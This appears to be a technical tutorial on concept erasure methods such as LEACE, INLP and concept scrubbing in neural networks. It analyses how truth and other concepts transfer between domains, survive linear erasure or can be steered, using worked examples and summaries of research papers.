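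Erasing A can also reduce transfer from B to C when B and C share no direction. Suppose δ_A = (2, 2), δ_B = (2, 0) and δ_C = (0, 2). Before erasure, B's probe has an AUROC of 0.50 on C. Because B and C each overlap with a different part of δ_A, erasing it changes δ_B to (1, −1) and δ_C to (−1, 1). These point in opposite directions, so the AUROC falls to 0.16. An inversion that appears only after erasure may be an artefact of this kind.

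### The capacity model

Ying and colleagues also tried to estimate how much structure each group of domains shares. Their model divides activation space into one subspace for every possible group of domains, containing the directions shared by exactly that group. The *capacity* d(c) is the dimensionality of the subspace for group c. A probe trained on domain A relies on that subspace by an amount w(A, c), which lies between zero and d(c), and is zero if A isn't in the group. The model then predicts AUROCs, measured as the amount above 0.5:

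- Before any erasure, the score of A's probe on B is the sum of w(A, c) over all groups that contain both A and B.
- After the erasure of truth in domain E, the score is the same sum without the groups that contain E.

An optimiser fits the capacities and reliances to the observed AUROCs, with a penalty on total capacity. It gave the highest capacities to groups of three to six domains, such as the group of ethical, definitional and logical truth. Ying and colleagues say this "mathematically validates" their hypothesis.

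The weak point is the assumption that erasing E removes every subspace E shares with other domains, when LEACE removes only one dimension. In the four-coordinate example, all three domains share one coordinate, and no two of them share anything else. But fitting the model exactly to the transfer scores gives a reliance of 0.22 on the subspace for each pair of domains, and only 0.12 on the subspace for all three. This happens because some transfer from B to C survives the erasure of A, and in the model that transfer can come only from a subspace that B and C share without A.

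The assumption also conflicts with the results for the probes that survived erasure. In the model, the sum of w(B, c) over all groups containing A and B is both the original score of B's probe on A and the amount by which erasing A lowers that probe's score on B. The definitional probe scored 0.49 above chance on empirical statements, so erasing empirical truth should lower its AUROC on definitional statements by 0.49. Ying and colleagues found essentially no change. They describe performance as a monotonic function of the sum, and a function that levels off could fit both results, but the optimisation equates the sum with the AUROC.

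The data also constrain the solution poorly. Eight domains, for example, would form 255 possible groups, giving 1,279 unknown capacities and reliances, while the original transfer matrix and one matrix for each of five erasures would supply at most 384 AUROCs. The solution therefore depends heavily on the penalty, which favours large groups because it counts each capacity once, however many domains share it. But the group of all domains can't explain any transfer that survives an erasure, so the optimiser may choose groups of intermediate size even if the network has none. This makes the range of three to six an unreliable estimate. It weakens the hypothesis only slightly, because the selective failures support intermediate directions without the model.

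### Erasing the domain label

The other experiment fits LEACE to the domain label, such as geography or arithmetic, and then tests whether this erasure makes a truth probe trained in one domain work better in another. The erasure gives every domain the same mean activation, by the equal-means theorem.

This can repair a misplaced threshold. Suppose false and true statements have means (0, 0) and (2, 0) in domain A, and (3, 3) and (5, 3) in domain B, with noise of variance 1. The difference between the true and false means is (2, 0) in both domains. A probe trained on A uses the first coordinate with a threshold of 1, so it labels almost every statement in B as true.

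| Edit | AUROC of A's probe on B | Accuracy of A's probe on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 51% |
| Subtract each domain's mean | 0.92 | 84% |
| LEACE on the domain label | 0.84 | 76% |

Subtracting each domain's mean fixes the threshold and leaves the AUROC unchanged. LEACE does slightly worse because the vector between the domain means, (3, 3), overlaps with the truth direction, so the edit removes some information about truth. If the domain means differed only along the first coordinate, LEACE would remove all of that information. Subtracting the means avoids this loss, but it requires knowing the domain of every new input.

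Both edits need the same share of true statements in every domain. If 80% of the statements in B were true, B's overall mean would lie closer to its true statements. Subtracting that mean would move the true statements too close to the threshold. Accuracy would then be 71% instead of 84%, lower than the 80% from always answering "true".

Two domains can have equal means and still have mean differences that point in different directions. In the earlier example, geography and arithmetic encode truth in opposite directions but their means are already equal, so neither edit changes anything.

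LEACE can align two domains' mean differences only if they differ along the few dimensions that separate the domain means. For example, suppose the mean differences are δ_A = (2, 2) and δ_B = (2, −2), and the domain means differ only in the second coordinate. Erasing the domain label deletes that coordinate and leaves (2, 0) in both domains, which raises the transfer AUROC from 0.50 to 0.92. A rise in AUROC, unlike a rise in accuracy alone, therefore shows that the mean differences pointed in different directions and that erasure brought them closer to alignment.

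### Evidence from languages

Early work of this kind treated languages as the domains. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, split the representations of mBERT, a version of BERT that covers 104 languages, into a language-specific and a language-neutral part. The neutral part was good enough to match words and sentences across languages, but not to estimate the quality of a machine translation.

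In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to split mBERT's representations into a language part and a language-neutral part. They ran 20 rounds of INLP, training classifiers to predict the language of random words from 15 languages. The removed directions formed the language part, and the remaining space formed the neutral part. They then sorted the words into as many clusters as there were languages and measured how well the clusters matched the languages, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

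| Part of the representation | Word embeddings | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 35.5% | 80.5% |
| Language part | 61.8% | 90.4% |
| Neutral part | 11.5% | 11.4% |

Gonen and colleagues also removed the language part while mBERT predicted words in English sentences. The share of English words among its ten most likely predictions fell from 78% to 41%. Many of the new predictions were translations, such as the Russian and Greek words for "mother". The average similarity in meaning between the original word and the predictions fell only from 0.47 to 0.44, so the projection did not simply add noise. A random projection of the same size would still have been a useful control, because 20 rounds with 15 languages can remove up to 300 of mBERT's 768 dimensions.

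These results show that much of a word's meaning survives the removal of language identity, but they don't test whether a concept probe then transfers better. Another of their experiments suggests that equalising means would only partly solve the problem. To translate an English word, they subtracted the average English embedding and added the average embedding of the target language. The correct translation was among the ten nearest words 46% of the time, compared with 24% without the shift. Prompting mBERT for the translation with a fill-in-the-blank sentence achieved 70%.

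In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to erase domain identity, either a document's source or its language. They tested ten embedding models, which turn a document into a single vector for search and clustering. In one multilingual search task, the right document ranked first for 83% of queries after erasure, up from 18%. Performance on unrelated benchmarks didn't fall.

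Truth probes may not benefit from erasure as much as search does. Search compares distances between documents in different languages, and a constant offset between languages can dominate those distances but has no effect on an AUROC. Fan and colleagues also warn that the erasure alters any content that correlates with the source. For example, if newspapers and congressional bills covered different subjects, erasing the source would remove some information about the subject.

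The closest test of probe transfer is by Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*. They trained probes to detect questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", in eight languages. Even at the layer of Qwen2.5-7B where probes transferred best, accuracy fell from 89% to 79% when a probe trained on English was tested on Khmer. They tried two corrections, neither of which used premise labels from the new language:

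- *Mean shifting* adds a constant vector to the activations of the new language, so that their mean matches that of the training language.
- *Linear projection* multiplies the activations of the new language by a full matrix, which they fitted by least squares to map each question to its translation in the training language.

Mean shifting substantially improved transfer, and linear projection nearly closed the remaining gap. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap left after mean shifting to differences in orientation and scale between languages, which a constant shift can't correct. Because they measured accuracy, some of the benefit of mean shifting may come from better thresholds alone.

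Linear projection can succeed even if the languages didn't originally share a direction. Suppose δ_A = (2, 0) and δ_B = (0, 2), and each question's activations in B are those of its translation in A with the two coordinates swapped. Least squares would find the swap, and A's probe, which was at chance in B before the mapping, would then work as well in B as in A.

### Interpreting the outcomes

| Procedure | Possible outcome | What it supports | What else could explain it |
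|---|---|---|---|
| Erase truth in A, then train a new probe in B | B falls to chance | δ_B is parallel to δ_A | Too few examples in B to train a new probe |
| Erase truth in A, then train a new probe in B | B stays readable | δ_B is not exactly parallel to δ_A | Errors in the estimate of δ_A, or a feature correlated with truth |
| Erase truth in A, then test B's new probe on C | Transfer falls | B and C shared something along δ_A | B and C overlapped with different parts of δ_A |
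| Erase truth in A, then test B's new probe on C | Transfer survives | B and C share something outside δ_A | Part of a direction common to all three domains survived |
| Erase the domain label, then test A's probe on B | Accuracy rises but AUROC doesn't | The domains differed by an offset that misplaced the threshold | A different share of true statements in each domain |
| Erase the domain label, then test A's probe on B | AUROC rises | The erasure removed a disagreement between δ_A and δ_B | The new probe relies less on a confound specific to A |
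| Erase the domain label, then test A's probe on B | AUROC stays low | δ_A and δ_B point in different directions | The erasure removed part of the concept too |
| Map B's activations onto A's with a full matrix, then test A's probe on B | Transfer becomes nearly perfect | The two domains are linearly related | The matrix rotated one encoding onto a separate one |

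## What can survive linear erasure

The comparisons between domains in the last section assume that the erasure worked. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the fitting data as a whole. The concept can survive in nonlinear form, in individual tokens, in new data or within subgroups. In each case, a standard linear probe may fail to detect truth that a different probe or a later layer can still recover.

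### Nonlinear information

Suppose that activations along one coordinate are normally distributed with mean 0 for both true and false statements, but with standard deviation 1 for true statements and 3 for false ones. The means are equal, so LEACE changes nothing, and the coordinate has an AUROC of 0.50. But its absolute value averages 0.80 for true statements and 2.39 for false ones, and has an AUROC of 0.80. With ten independent coordinates like this one, the sum of their squares has an AUROC above 0.99.

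A network can compute |x| with two ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, so |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). After a layer with these two units, the class means differ and a linear probe works again.

The classes can also differ only in how coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, but their correlation is 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones. Neither coordinate alone carries information about the class. Yet |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|, which four ReLU units can compute, averages 1.01 for true statements and −1.01 for false ones.

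Truth could plausibly be recovered after linear erasure from two other features. A statement about a city is true if it names the right country without "not", or the wrong country with "not". If one coordinate is 1 for the right country and −1 for the wrong one, and another is 1 without "not" and −1 with it, their product is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Erasing a separate truth direction leaves both coordinates in place, so a later layer can recompute truth from them.

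Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, observed a concept surviving in nonlinear form in DINOv2, a vision model. They trained the model to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using pictures in which the background (land or water) always matched the type of bird. During training, they used LEACE to erase the concept of background at layer 9.

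| Probe for the background at layer 9 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The original direction | 0.44 |
| A new linear probe | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear probes, original and new | Above 0.98 |

After LEACE equalised the class means at layer 9, both kinds of linear probe worked again within two layers. The classes still had different covariances, and later layers turned that difference back into a difference in means. When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at the last layer instead, the nonlinear probe could no longer detect the background either.

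This network's training continued with the eraser in place and strongly favored keeping the background, because the background predicted the right answer perfectly. A frozen language model can't adapt to an eraser in this way, so it may leak less. But Fel and colleagues argue that every ReLU layer carries some information of this kind and that training strengthens it, so a frozen model could still leak.

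Continued training also makes a fixed direction unreliable. In a related experiment, Fel and colleagues penalised the network for relying on the original background direction, and training shifted the background information to a different direction. Recomputing the direction every 100 training steps largely prevented this. Anyone who erases a concept during fine-tuning should therefore refit the eraser as training proceeds.

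To detect nonlinear leakage, we can train a small neural network as a probe on the erased activations. Giving a linear probe all the squares and products of the coordinates would also work in principle, but an activation with 8,192 entries has about 34 million of them. If the nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is still there, but the original network may not have computed truth, since the probe might combine the country and "not" coordinates itself. To remove what remains, we can use a nonlinear eraser or apply a fresh linear erasure after each later layer, as Belrose and colleagues did with parts of speech. Repeated erasure stops later layers from restoring the linear signal, but it changes the activations more than a single erasure does.

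### Recovery from other tokens

An eraser fitted to activations averaged over tokens guarantees erasure only for that average. The next attention step also averages over tokens, but may weight them differently.

For example, let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and suppose the statement's two tokens have activations (t, t) and (t, −t). Their average is (t, 0), so LEACE fitted to this average erases only the first coordinate. The second coordinate is still t in the first token and −t in the second. If an attention head weights the tokens by 0.75 and 0.25, their second coordinates combine to 0.5t, and truth is perfectly readable again.

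*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* found that an erased concept recovered almost completely after one attention step. The model, AION-1, uses nine tokens for a galaxy's brightness and dust measurements and 576 for patches of its image. The concept was the galaxy's spatial extent, measured by how much of its light falls outside a small central aperture. The researchers fitted LEACE to the average output of the first block for about 54,000 galaxies. They then applied it to every token, ran the rest of the encoder, and trained new linear probes at each stage.

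| Stage | R² without erasure | R² with erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1, where they erased | 0.903 | 0.000 |
| After the attention step in block 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 |

A control eraser fitted to shuffled labels left an R² of 0.902 at the output of block 1. The real erasure had therefore removed spatial extent specifically, and the model restored nearly all of it in a single step.

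The recovery was less complete for the model's main task, predicting redshift, a proxy for distance. Redshift could be read from the end of the encoder with an R² of 0.918 without erasure, 0.908 with the control eraser and 0.865 with the real one. The restored information about spatial extent evidently didn't fully replace the original representation. The experiment doesn't show whether the encoder recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one, so the two-token example is only one possible mechanism.

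Fitting the eraser to individual tokens doesn't necessarily help. Suppose we give every token its input's label and fit the eraser on all the tokens together. If every input has the same number of tokens, the covariance between activations and labels is the same as it is for the inputs' average activations. In the two-token example, LEACE would again erase only the first coordinate.

Calculating a separate covariance for each token position does help. In the example, these covariances point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so erasing both directions removes everything. But with 576 image patches, this could remove most of the 768 dimensions in AION-1's activations. A compromise for language models would be to calculate a covariance for each of a few kinds of token, such as the last word and the full stop. Otherwise, the best available remedy is again to repeat the erasure at later layers.

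Ying and colleagues also averaged activations over tokens. This doesn't affect their erasure results, because they trained the new probes on averages too and didn't run the model on the edited activations. Anyone who does run the model on edited activations should train new probes at every later layer, on both individual tokens and averages.

### Held-out data

After LEACE, the class means usually still differ slightly in new data, and a common experimental design hides this leakage. If researchers fit the eraser and train the new probe on the same examples, the class means are equal in the probe's training data, so the probe learns to predict a constant. It then performs at chance on held-out examples, even if their class means differ.

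Naowarat and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data three ways. They fit the concept subspace on the first part, train a probe on the edited activations of the second, and test the probe on the third. The table gives the accuracy of these probes after LEACE and after projecting out the weights of a logistic regression.

| Concept and model | Before erasure | After LEACE | After removing logistic regression's weights | Always guessing the most common class |
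|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BERT | 99.1% | 58.6% | 98.7% | 53.5% |
| Gender, fine-tuned BERT | 96.1% | 68.5% | 92.7% | 53.5% |
| Profession, BERT | 74.7% | 30.0% | 63.8% | 30.0% |
| Profession, fine-tuned BERT | 84.1% | 38.0% | 84.1% | 30.0% |
| Speech sound, HuBERT | 87.8% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 7.8% |
| Speaker, HuBERT | 79.9% | 54.4% | 63.0% | 2.7% |

The biographies are the ones from the earlier gender experiments, and the fine-tuned BERT was trained to predict profession from them. HuBERT is a speech model. LEACE left much less information behind than logistic regression in every row, but it reduced accuracy to the guessing level only for profession in the original BERT. The logistic regression subspace for gender is particularly misleading because a probe inside it was 99.3% accurate, so it seems to contain all the gender information, yet removing it hardly changed anything.

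Some leakage comes from sampling error. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the original signal is strong, the squared gap between the class means that remains in new data grows with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples used to fit the eraser. Beyond that, the signal's exact strength hardly matters. For two classes of equal size, the remaining gap is about 2√(d/n) standard deviations, or 0.65 in the last section's example with 100 dimensions and 960 statements. Reducing the gap to 0.1 standard deviations, an AUROC of 0.53, would take about 40,000 statements.

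Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE to 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. Directions that distinguish the first group may not distinguish the second, so more examples of the same kind wouldn't fix the leakage in the speaker row. When they fitted LEACE and trained the probe on the same speakers, leakage fell to chance.

They also tried fitting the eraser to 1,172 speakers and removing more dimensions:

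| Dimensions removed | Accuracy at identifying new speakers | Error rate for speech sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% |

Removing 700 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions almost erased speaker identity but tripled the error rate for speech sounds. A truth eraser fitted to five domains may have the same problem with a sixth. If truth shifts activations along a new direction there, the eraser won't have been fitted to remove it, so researchers need more domains as well as more examples.

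### Information within subgroups

When geography and arithmetic encode truth in opposite directions, as in an earlier example, the two shifts cancel when the domains are pooled, so LEACE leaves truth readable within each domain.

He and colleagues call what survives within such groups *conditional leakage*, and prove that overall erasure sometimes makes it unavoidable. The covariance between activations and truth labels is the sum of two parts. The first is the average covariance within domains, and the second comes from differences between the domains' mean activations when some domains have a higher proportion of true statements than others. LEACE makes the sum zero, so if the second part is nonzero after erasure, the first must cancel it, and truth remains linearly readable within at least one domain.

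Suppose that 80% of geography statements and 20% of arithmetic statements are true, and the domains are the same size. The first coordinate is 1 for geography and 0 for arithmetic, and the second is 1 for true and 0 for false, plus noise. The overall mean difference for truth is (0.6, 1). Once an eraser removes it, the only linear score left is a multiple of x₁ − 0.6x₂, which has these averages:

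| Domain | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Arithmetic | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Both together | 0.2 | 0.2 |

True and false statements have the same average score overall, as LEACE guarantees. Within each domain, true statements score 0.6 lower than false ones, so truth can still be read there after erasure, but with its sign reversed.

He and colleagues tested this on medical images. Hospitals may want to share a vision model's activations for chest X-rays so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients had a chest tube. In their dataset of 19,237 X-rays, 39% of patients with a collapsed lung had a tube, compared with 1% of the others. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUROC of about 0.89.

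After LEACE erased the tube label, a probe trained to detect the tube across all patients did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. A privacy audit that compared the two would have passed the erased data, but probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. This within-group detectability, called conditional leakage, also survived LEACE in all four vision models tested on 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs. The results of the overall and within-group audits differed more when the two attributes were more closely related.

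Their remedy, *TC-LEACE*, erases the covariance within each group instead of the overall covariance. It applies a single function to every activation, so new inputs don't need group labels. In the geography and arithmetic example, it would delete the second coordinate and keep the first. A probe could then predict whether a statement is true only from its domain.

On the X-rays, TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier of collapsed lungs had lost under LEACE. Its conditional leakage stayed within a margin of LEACE's that the researchers had set in advance. The drawback is that the tube can again be predicted from the activations through its correlation with the diagnosis.

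Studies of truth can avoid this conflict by giving every domain the same share of true statements. Erasing truth within each domain then also erases it overall. To check for conditional leakage, we can train and test a separate probe in each domain and report every score, since an average can hide a strong signal in one domain. This only works for groups we know to separate. For example, if we don't separate affirmative from negated statements, we won't notice a signal that cancels between them.

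### Nonlinear erasure

A stronger kind of eraser tries to make the whole distribution of activations the same in every class, not just the mean. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with an orthogonal projection that they train by gradient descent. It minimises the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares the similarity of activations within and between classes:

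MMD² = (average similarity within class 1) + (average similarity within class 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the classes).

The similarity of two activations x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s²), where s sets the distance at which similarity fades. With s = 1, the average similarity is 0.58 within the class with standard deviation 1, 0.23 within the class with standard deviation 3, and 0.30 between the two classes. MMD² is therefore about 0.20, even though the means are equal. With this similarity function, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

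The researcher chooses how many dimensions the projection keeps. Keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of the other information. In the example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, keeping only the first coordinate makes the two classes identical but deletes half of the space. No useful projection exists if the classes differ in every direction. A small estimated discrepancy doesn't guarantee that the class means are exactly equal, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also describe a version that first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE.

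They report better nonlinear erasure than earlier methods on word vectors, biographies and tweets. Classifiers trained on the edited activations were also fairer but moderately less accurate.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, replace the projection with two neural networks. An encoder turns the activation x into a new representation z, and a decoder tries to reconstruct x from z and the concept label c. Training minimises

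(average squared reconstruction error) + λ × (statistical dependence between z and c).

The decoder receives the label separately, so z doesn't need to contain it. For example, suppose false statements have activations spread evenly between 0 and 1, and true ones between 2 and 3. LEACE has to delete this coordinate entirely. An encoder can instead subtract 2 from every activation above 1, which gives both classes the same distribution and keeps each statement's position within it. The decoder adds 2 back for true statements.

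Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept, z keeps as much information about the activation as any concept-free representation could. They note that training may not reach these conditions. On BERT's representations of biographies, they report less gender leakage at a given profession accuracy than with any other method they compared, including one that used profession labels during training.

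The proof also needs two assumptions that are doubtful for truth. The first is that the activation determines the concept exactly, which fails whenever a model lacks the information to determine whether a statement is true. The second is that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept, but text likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with truth in Marks and Tegmark's city statements. Small violations of independence caused only small losses in a simulation by Simai and colleagues, but a correlation of 0.85 is not a small violation.

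The encoder's output can't go straight back into the original network, because the later layers were trained on ordinary activations. One solution is to decode every input with the same label, such as "false". The decoded activations then depend only on z, so they are independent of truth if z is.

Even perfect nonlinear erasure can leave conditional leakage. He et al. give an example with two independent coin flips and a representation that records only whether they match. The representation alone contains no information about the first flip, but someone who also knows the second can work out the first.

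### Multiclass and stacked classifiers

A concept may survive linear erasure even if the edited activations go only into a linear classifier. The classifier's prediction isn't a linear function of its input, so a second classifier that sees only the predictions may recover the concept. In 2023, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell studied this problem using the notion of *log-linear guardedness*, which means that no classifier of the logistic regression type can predict the concept directly from the representation.

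Suppose that along one coordinate, x, women's biographies have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and men's have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Logistic regression can't predict gender from x. A profession classifier gives "nurse" a score of x, "surgeon" a score of −x and "journalist" a score of 1.5, and chooses the profession with the highest score. It chooses "journalist" whenever |x| is below 1.5, which happens for 87% of the women and 38% of the men. A second classifier, given only the predicted profession, can identify gender with 74% accuracy.

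Every score in this example is linear, but choosing the largest one is a nonlinear step, since the larger of x and −x is |x|. With only two professions, the classifier has a single threshold and usually leaks less, but it can still leak. If it predicts "surgeon" whenever x is above 1, it does so for 16% of the women and 37% of the men. An auditor can detect this by trying to predict the erased concept from the classifier's final outputs, including its probabilities if users can see them.

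### Checks before claiming that a concept is gone

1. Fit the eraser, train the new probes and test them on three separate sets of examples. Keep statements about the same fact in the same set.
2. Train both linear and nonlinear probes on the edited activations. Compare their scores with those for the original activations and for an eraser fitted to shuffled labels.
3. Make sure the probes could detect a small leak. One way is to add a weak, known difference between the classes to the edited activations and see whether a new probe finds it.
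4. Test each domain separately, along with other groups in which the signal might reverse, such as affirmative and negated statements. If the share of true statements differs between groups, compare each overall score with a guess based on the group label alone.
5. If the edited activations go back into the model, train new probes at every later layer, on individual tokens and on averages. If they go into another classifier, test its outputs too.
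6. Measure how well probes can still read other concepts, because an eraser that destroys most of the activation will pass all the earlier checks.
7. Limit the claim to what the probes tested. For example, "new linear probes couldn't read truth from averaged activations at layer 33 in five held-out test sets" is a much narrower claim than "the model no longer represents truth".

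## Testing whether the model uses a direction

A probe can read a label that the model doesn't use, as Sevetlidis's appended coordinate showed. A probe's direction can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. Suppose both coordinates of an activation are 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but the later layers multiply the first by 2 and the second by 0. A probe trained on both coordinates would weight them equally. A step of length 1 along its direction, (0.71, 0.71), changes the answer by 1.41, while a step of the same length along the first coordinate changes it by 2.

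*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) gives a realistic example of a concept that a probe can read but that may not affect the model's output. A model reads a sentence quoting a toxic remark from a harassment report, followed by "The platform", and predicts "removed". A toxicity probe may score this text highly even though the predicted word is harmless.

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers can erase it or add more of it and measure what the model does.

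### Amnesic probing

The earlier comparison of INLP and LEACE on BERT used *amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. Researchers erase a concept at one layer, run the later layers as usual, and measure how far the model's performance falls compared with no edit. They then do the same with a control edit. If performance falls much further when the concept is erased than it does after the control edit, the model was probably using the erased information.

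In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues found that erasing part of speech from BERT did little harm until layer 8 and the most harm at layer 11. But probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers. The layer where a probe best predicts a concept may therefore not be the layer where erasing it matters most, so probe accuracy is not a reliable way to choose where to intervene.

The mild effect at early layers is harder to interpret. Erasing a concept at a single layer may do little harm even if the model depends on that concept, because later layers can sometimes recover it from other tokens or from nonlinear traces.

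### Concept scrubbing

*Concept scrubbing* applies LEACE at every layer in a single run to prevent later layers from recovering the erased concept. INLP can't be used this way because deleting dozens or hundreds of dimensions at each layer makes the output incoherent.

Fitting an eraser to each layer of the unedited model and then switching them all on can fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. Suppose that truth shifts the unedited model's activations at layer 2 by (2, 1). The first coordinate is copied from layer 1, and layer 2 computes the second from other features, such as the country named and the word "not". If the noise is equal in every direction, an eraser fitted to these activations deletes the direction (2, 1).

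Once we erase truth at layer 1, layer 2 can no longer copy it, so truth shifts layer 2 by only (0, 1). The eraser for (2, 1) turns this shift into (−0.4, 0.8), which a linear probe can still detect. We need an eraser fitted to the activations that layer 2 produces after the edit at layer 1.

Belrose and colleagues therefore fit the erasers in order:

1. Run all the fitting text up to the first layer and fit LEACE there.
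2. Apply the eraser and pass the edited activations to the next layer.
3. Fit LEACE to the activations that result, and repeat until the last layer.

Storing the activations between steps took up to 500 GB in their experiments. Recomputing them from the start for each layer saves this space, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

They used this method in 2023 to test how much language models depended on part of speech. They measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower values are better. The random control deletes as many dimensions at each layer as the concept eraser does. SAL, an older eraser, also removes all the linear information about the labels, but it makes a larger edit because it ignores correlations between the activation's entries.

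| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models depend heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. Erasing this information from LLaMA-13B raised the loss by 1.18 bits with LEACE and 2.60 bits with SAL, so more than half of SAL's effect was avoidable damage. Using SAL alone would have led to a large overestimate of how much the model depends on part of speech.

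LEACE probably causes some damage of this kind too. Predicting each token from its overall frequency alone gives a loss of 2.66 bits per byte for the Pythia models, and Pythia-12B did worse than that after scrubbing. Losing part of speech shouldn't make a model worse than one that ignores context, so some of the increase in loss must come from later layers receiving activations unlike any they had in training.

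### Controls for an erasure

The random control above matches the concept eraser in rank, but not in the size of the change. Deleting a direction moves centred activations by a mean squared distance equal to the variance along it. For a random direction, this is the average variance per dimension. If activations have 5,120 entries, deleting 17 random dimensions removes about 0.33% of the total variance. The directions that separate nouns from verbs probably account for far more of it. The LLaMA results therefore show that deleting a few random dimensions is harmless, but they don't rule out that any edit as large as LEACE's would do harm, whatever it removed.

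There are several ways to match the size:

- Delete random directions drawn from the leading principal components, choosing a set that removes as much variance as the concept eraser.
- Move each activation in a random direction by the same distance that LEACE moved it.
- Erase an unrelated concept with the same number of classes and a similar mean squared change.

Erasing an unrelated concept is the most demanding control, because it also removes information the model may need. If it harms the model's overall performance as much as erasing part of speech does, there is little evidence that the model relies on part of speech in particular.

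Overall performance is also a crude measure of behaviour. Belrose and colleagues call for experiments on narrower concepts that test whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) moved towards this in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese and to turn sentences into logical formulas. In one experiment, the training sentences contained phrases such as "the pen on the table" only as direct objects, and the test sentences used similar phrases as indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat".

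The full translation model got 47% of these test sentences right. A subnetwork that Kumon and Yanaka found by pruning the model got 91%. They then scrubbed either phrase boundaries or grammatical relations from every layer, and also tried scrubbing only the labels for one kind of phrase. Scrubbing all phrase boundaries reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero on both tasks, translation and producing logical formulas. Scrubbing all grammatical relations did the same for logical formulas but not for translation. They conclude that the subnetwork uses syntax but also has a method that doesn't depend on it, which a single figure for the overall drop in accuracy could not have supported.

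### Steering with general and specific directions

For the steering test, Ying and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 14 domain-specific directions and one domain-general direction from Stratified INLP.

They used 1,024 factual questions with verified answers. They paired each correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, taken from another question, so that a person's name was always paired with another person's name. For each question q, they computed

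diff(q) = log P(a⁺ | q) − log P(a⁻ | q).

They then added −2 times a direction to the output of the feed-forward block at layer 15 and measured the change in diff. A positive change means the model separates the correct answer from the wrong one more strongly.

| Direction | Mean change, all questions | Change on the 10% of questions where the model was most confident |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific (average) | +0.05 | about +0.10 |
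| Domain-general | −0.07 | about −0.11 |

These effects are small. A change of +0.05 multiplies the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 1.05, and a change of −0.07 multiplies it by 0.93. Steering had almost no effect on questions where the model initially gave the wrong answer the higher probability. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that steering changed the model's confidence but did not reliably change its answers.

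The helpful directions also worked by making the wrong answer less likely, not the correct answer more likely. The wrong answers came from unrelated questions, so the model would rarely have given most of them anyway, and avoiding them is only a weak form of truthfulness. An effect this small needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. Steering with both +2 and −2 would be another useful check, because a direction the model uses should have roughly opposite effects for the two signs.

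### Why the general direction lowered the score

One explanation Ying and colleagues offer is that the general direction is a superposition of domain-specific directions, and only the domain-specific ones influence the output. The general direction could be a weighted sum of the directions the model originally used, as when pooling two unrelated domains produced the direction (1, 1) in an earlier example. It can't be a weighted sum of the 14 directions they steered with, because Stratified INLP makes those perpendicular to it.

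If the general direction is a blend of domain-specific directions, a step along it should have a weaker effect than a step along a specific direction, but not a negative one. Suppose each of 14 domains encodes truth along its own coordinate, with the same gap between true and false, and the answers to the test questions depend on only one of those coordinates. A step of length 1 along the general direction moves that coordinate by 1/√14 ≈ 0.27. A step of the same length along the specific direction that Stratified INLP finds for that domain moves it by 0.96. Both steps improve the answers.

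The other explanation is that a factual test favours factual directions. Many of the specific directions came from datasets of factual statements, while the general direction also had to separate honest answers from flattering ones. The direction specific to flattery lowered the score even more than the general one did. If the general direction contains a flattery component, that component could outweigh the useful part of the direction on factual questions. This explains the negative sign better than blending alone, although both explanations could be true.

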